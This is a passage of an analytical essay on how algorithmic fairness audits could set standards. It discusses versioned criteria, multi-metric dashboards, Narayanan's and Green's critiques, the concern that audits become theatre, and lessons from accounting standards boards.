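| 2027 data (ratio 0.82) | Pass | Fail |
| 2029 data (ratio 0.84) | Pass | Fail |

The table shows that the tool improved slightly between 2027 and 2029 while the rule became stricter. Someone who saw only the published verdicts, a pass in 2027 and a fail in 2029, might conclude that the tool had got worse. The auditor needs the old data as well as the old verdict to fill in the other two cells. Having the old data also allowed American hospitals to correct their kidney waiting lists.

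Versioning lets people see why a verdict changed over time, though it doesn't prevent the change. It should also help auditors in one place agree more, provided they use the same version. It doesn't reduce disagreement between audits in two countries that adopt different criteria.

One objection is that a company will choose an easy criterion. The supplier of the hiring program would declare true positive rates as its criterion and avoid selection rates. As with Europe's bias profiles, having to declare first gives little protection if the supplier already knows its figures. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) observe that nobody would accept a business that set the standards for auditing its own accounts.

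The objection rules out letting the company choose alone, but the procedure doesn't require that. Jafta and colleagues refer contested declarations to the regulator. A milder remedy is a public default that companies may depart from if they explain why. If forty suppliers of hiring tools declare a minimum ratio of 0.8 and one declares 0.7, applicants and journalists will know whom to question. This remedy requires the declarations to be published, but under the European draft only the authorities would see them.

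A harder problem is raised by Charles Lindblom's 1959 paper on "muddling through," which Narayanan thinks the field has neglected. Lindblom, a political scientist, argued that officials can't rank their values in the abstract. They find out how much freedom they would give up for security only when they choose between particular policies. If he was right, the first version of any fairness criterion will be partly a guess, and its drafters will learn what they wanted from the cases it gets wrong. Scheduled revision helps, but companies can't plan for a criterion that changes every few months.

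### Several metrics and no verdict

An auditor could also keep several conflicting fairness metrics instead of choosing one. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that the conflict between metrics is useful and that researchers should stop trying to remove it. Their main reason is moral. Each metric expresses some group's idea of fairness, so dropping one leaves that group unrepresented. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour rewards in proportion to merit, while people from collectivist cultures gave more weight to equality and need. They also argue that a concept like fairness has no single defining feature, so several partial measures capture more of it than any one does.

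Their third reason is practical. A model trained to do well on one score tends to exploit quirks of that score, which is harder when it must also meet conflicting goals. Their evidence comes mostly from general machine learning, including a system that labels objects in pictures of rooms and estimates their distance, so it applies only indirectly to fairness audits.

Dai and Xiao want dashboards that show all the metrics, with an acceptable band for each and a record of the values behind it, instead of a single verdict. Auditors who use the same data and definitions should get the same figures, but it is unclear whether anyone can act on them. Suppose an employer can buy either the original hiring program or a more accurate one, and both screen the same 100 applicants from each group, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

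| (group A, group B) | Original program | Rival program |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80%, 80% | 90%, 90% |
| False positive rate | 20%, 20% | 10%, 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 80%, 63% | 90%, 79% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The rival finds more of the qualified people in both groups, makes fewer mistakes and narrows the gap in predictive value. Its impact ratio is worse because it selects fewer unqualified people, and more of those were in group B. A qualified applicant from group B should prefer the rival, while someone who doubts the employer's test of who is qualified might prefer the original. Neither can tell from the dashboard which program is fairer, but each can use it to defend a choice. A dashboard is most useful for finding cases where one program is better on every row, because all readers could then agree.

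It can also show what an improvement costs. Dai and Xiao cite a result by Zhao and Gordon for programs with equal selection rates:

(error rate in group A) + (error rate in group B) ≥ |p_A − p_B|

Here p_A and p_B are the base rates, and an error is either rejecting a qualified person or hiring an unqualified one. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. An employer with perfect knowledge who hired 40 people from each group of 100 would reject 10 qualified people in group A and hire 10 unqualified people in group B. That is an error rate of 10% in each group, which adds up to exactly the minimum. If the dashboard listed only impact ratios, it would show the improvement but not these errors.

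New York's rules are a cruder version of the same idea, with many published ratios and no pass mark. An applicant who reads the ratios can decide not to apply, but she cannot make the employer do anything. The rules lack what *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) calls procedural pluralism, which means sharing authority over how people frame the problem, choose the evidence, evaluate the system, revise it and hear appeals. The paper distinguishes this from outcome pluralism, which means representing many views in a system's outputs or options. A dashboard can include a row for every view without giving anyone who holds those views any authority. Somebody also has to choose the rows, since no finite list includes every possible metric.

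### Judging the institution

Narayanan thinks that audits of the model, however many metrics they report, examine the wrong object. His argument for calling algorithmic fairness a category error has roughly these steps:

1. Whether an automated decision is just depends on what happens to people and how the institution treats them.
2. This depends on the whole institution, including the purpose of the prediction, what officials do with it and whether anyone can appeal.
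3. Fairness metrics describe only the algorithm's outputs.
4. To call an algorithm fair on the strength of those metrics is therefore to credit one part with a quality that only the whole can have.

Good evidence supports the second premise. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. Megan Stevenson found that the disparity came from how judges in different counties responded, not from the scores. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient after the change than judges in mixed urban counties, while Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. An auditor who examined only the scores could have missed the disparity.

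Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, and defendants would still have struggled to challenge their scores. Similarly, suppliers of hiring software advertise that they have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its predictions work at all. Employers also use these tools mostly to fill lower-paid jobs, in shops and call centres, and comparing groups within one system would not show that.

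But the fourth step of Narayanan's argument is too strong. A gap in error rates can be worth investigating even if it isn't itself discrimination, just as a doctor should investigate a high temperature even though it isn't an illness. Narayanan accepts this, since the textbook he co-wrote describes fairness metrics as diagnostics that may reveal a discriminatory system. His argument works against certifying an algorithm as fair, but is much weaker against reporting a gap in error rates as a reason to look further.

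He adds that few of the dozens of known cases were adequately remedied by treating them as discrimination. He gives three reasons: some disparities are symptoms of broken institutions, some harms come from a lack of appeals, and some disputes are political. He also names cases that went better. Amazon scrapped its CV screener after finding it was biased against women. Police in Durham, England, changed a program that predicted reoffending over concern that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Facebook built a system to make the audience for certain advertisements more balanced.

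The Facebook case shows both the use and the limits of a bias finding. Facebook agreed to the change in 2022 to settle a housing discrimination case that the US Justice Department could hardly have brought without evidence of skewed delivery. Basileal Imana and colleagues later tested the system with real advertisements. It reduced the disparity but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw a housing advertisement for the same money. An auditor who measured only the gap between groups would have recorded an improvement and missed the drop in the number of people reached.

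The Dutch welfare scandal, which brought down the government in 2021, supports Narayanan's argument less than he suggests. He attributes the scandal to the lack of appeals, which was a large part of it, but the Dutch data protection authority had also found in 2020 that the tax office used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way. A bias check would have found a problem, though it would not have given the accused parents a hearing.

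He proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies" as wholes, using the methods of social science. He cites the example of Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather spend a given time in jail or be the victim of a given crime. They concluded from the answers that no existing risk score can pick out defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. These answers are a better basis for a threshold than convention, but they come from another survey, with the usual problems of wording and sampling.

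The wider view does not remove the need for a standard either. In 2016, reporters found that white residents in some American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Narayanan argues that democratic politics should decide how much disparity is acceptable. He may well be right, but an auditor who examines Amazon before the public has decided still has no limit on disparity to apply.

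### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, is more specific about what to do instead. He points out that even a perfect predictor would sustain racial inequality in the bail system. It would satisfy both sides in the COMPAS dispute, but courts that followed it would still jail Black defendants more often because of conditions that past discrimination helped create.

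Green's method has three steps. The first is to ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, Green accepts the ordinary metrics. If either is true, the second step is to look for relational and structural reforms. A relational reform reduces the disparity before anyone makes a prediction, for instance through better schools and housing. A structural reform limits the harm people can suffer as a result of the prediction. For example, several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green cites evidence that reoffending did not rise. He waits until the third step to ask whether an algorithm could help, perhaps by speeding up the clearing of old criminal records.

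The structural reforms are the more persuasive part, because they make the argument over false positive rates matter less without having to settle it. But the word "escape" overstates what an auditor can do. A court that commissions an audit this year can't wait for schools to become equal, and Green's first step is likely to divide auditors more than any metric does. The Office of Legal Counsel and a civil rights group would sincerely disagree about whether a disparity in hiring reflects a hierarchy.

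*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) turns the same concern into four questions that an auditor could add to an existing assessment.

| Question | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation |
| Who controls the system? | Whether the contract allows independent testing and a change of supplier |
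| Who receives the benefits and bears the errors? | Whether savings for the institution become delays, paperwork or appeals for applicants |
| Who can contest the decision? | Whether a rejected person can reach someone with the power to change the result, and how quickly |

Most of these are questions of fact, so two auditors with access to the contracts should agree on the answers, perhaps more readily than on who is qualified for a job. Asking the first question might have revealed, before anyone calculated a disparity, that the hospital program used cost as a stand-in for illness. The questions also apply across countries, because a right of appeal means much the same in Japan as in the United States.

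The power test has no pass mark. An employer could give honest but bad answers to all four questions without facing any consequences. Ragnedda and Ruiu would build the test into existing procedures. For example, they suggest that the EU should require public bodies to involve affected groups in consequential uses of AI, which the AI Act currently only encourages "where appropriate". Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, go further and want the public to have standing in court and a chance to contest a company's documentation. That would give the fourth question some force, but it would leave the standard to judges, who take years to rule and don't always agree.

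### Whether audits make harmful systems look fair

Critics' more serious complaint, beyond incompleteness, is that audits can do harm by making a bad system respectable. *Fairness Audits as Theater* describes how this might happen. A company hires an auditor, who picks metrics that suit the company. The company files the report, keeps using the system, and can then cite the audit in court and in its advertising. Ragnedda and Ruiu call a related risk "bias laundering". Engineers turn a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, and an audit then gives that choice authority with the public. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

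Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made this complaint about other audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that British institutions had adopted them largely as "rituals of verification". Auditors can rarely inspect the quality of teaching or medicine directly, so they inspect the organisation's own quality controls. Organisations then put their effort into having controls that auditors can inspect. A European authority that checks whether a bias profile is complete, without repeating the tests, would be doing what Power described.

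Some evidence from New York fits the charge, since auditors there told researchers about clients who paid for an audit and then withheld it. But the case histories in *Fairness Audits as Theater* are unreliable. According to the essay, Amazon kept using its screener after learning of the bias, but Narayanan lists it among the tools that companies abandoned. The essay also states that the hospital program predicted death and that the developer fixed it by removing race, but the program predicted costs and had never used race. Finally, the essay reports that Black defendants were "45% more likely" to get a false high-risk label from COMPAS, mistaking their false positive rate for the gap between the races.

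Narayanan, a critic of bias audits, is more cautious. He finds it unclear whether they merely fail to help or make things worse, because it is hard to test whether a small improvement prevents a larger reform. Much probably depends on who pays for the audit. ProPublica's work on COMPAS was also an audit, and it damaged the program's reputation.

### How accountants handle changing conventions

Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine and apply conventions that keep changing, yet investors rely on their audits. Manheim and colleagues think AI auditing should copy the institution that supports this system, a permanent standards board. The United States has the Financial Accounting Standards Board, and most other countries use the rules of the International Accounting Standards Board. Both boards revise their rules as business changes and answer questions about new cases.

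The rules on leases show how this works. An old American rule treated a lease as a purchase if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value, and the company then had to show the debt on its balance sheet. Companies therefore drafted leases that came to just under 90%. Manheim and colleagues expect companies to respond the same way to any numerical limit on bias, because a company that finds compliance expensive will go as close to the limit as it can. Both boards eventually replaced their rules, and since 2019 large companies have had to show nearly all leases longer than a year. Many companies suddenly appeared to owe billions more, though they had not borrowed more. Investors could make sense of this because the new rules were numbered, had a starting date and came with instructions for comparing the new figures with the old ones.

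An accountant's opinion is also narrower than a fairness certificate. It covers whether the accounts follow a named set of rules, not whether the company is well run. As Manheim and colleagues note, a company with more debts than assets hasn't failed its audit, because the auditor's job was to establish the debts. A fairness auditor could likewise report that a tool met version 2 of a criterion without calling the tool fair. Manheim and colleagues add that auditors should disclose serious problems even if the company fixes them during the audit, since otherwise it could avoid ever failing by quietly repairing each fault as it comes up.

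They lean towards broad principles rather than detailed rules, and cite research that found better auditing under principles. The record in fairness is less encouraging, since American lenders have worked under broad principles for fifty years and still test their models in very different ways. Accountants also have professional training, licences and regulators who inspect their work, and few AI auditors have any of these.

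Even so, accounting rules still differ from place to place. American rules let a company value its inventory as if it sold the newest items first, but international rules do not. Enforcement also became serious only after scandals. Congress did not create a regulator to inspect the auditors of listed companies until 2002, after the energy company Enron had collapsed despite clean audit reports.

The comparison is weakest on who wants the standard. Investors can refuse to buy shares in a company whose accounts they can't compare with others, so most companies gain something from common rules. Rejected applicants can't put similar pressure on an employer. An AI standards board would therefore depend on governments to make companies use its criteria. Manheim and colleagues leave companies, auditors and regulators to negotiate the board's funding and membership. They want the people whom AI systems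 harm to have a say in the standards, but don't include them in those negotiations.
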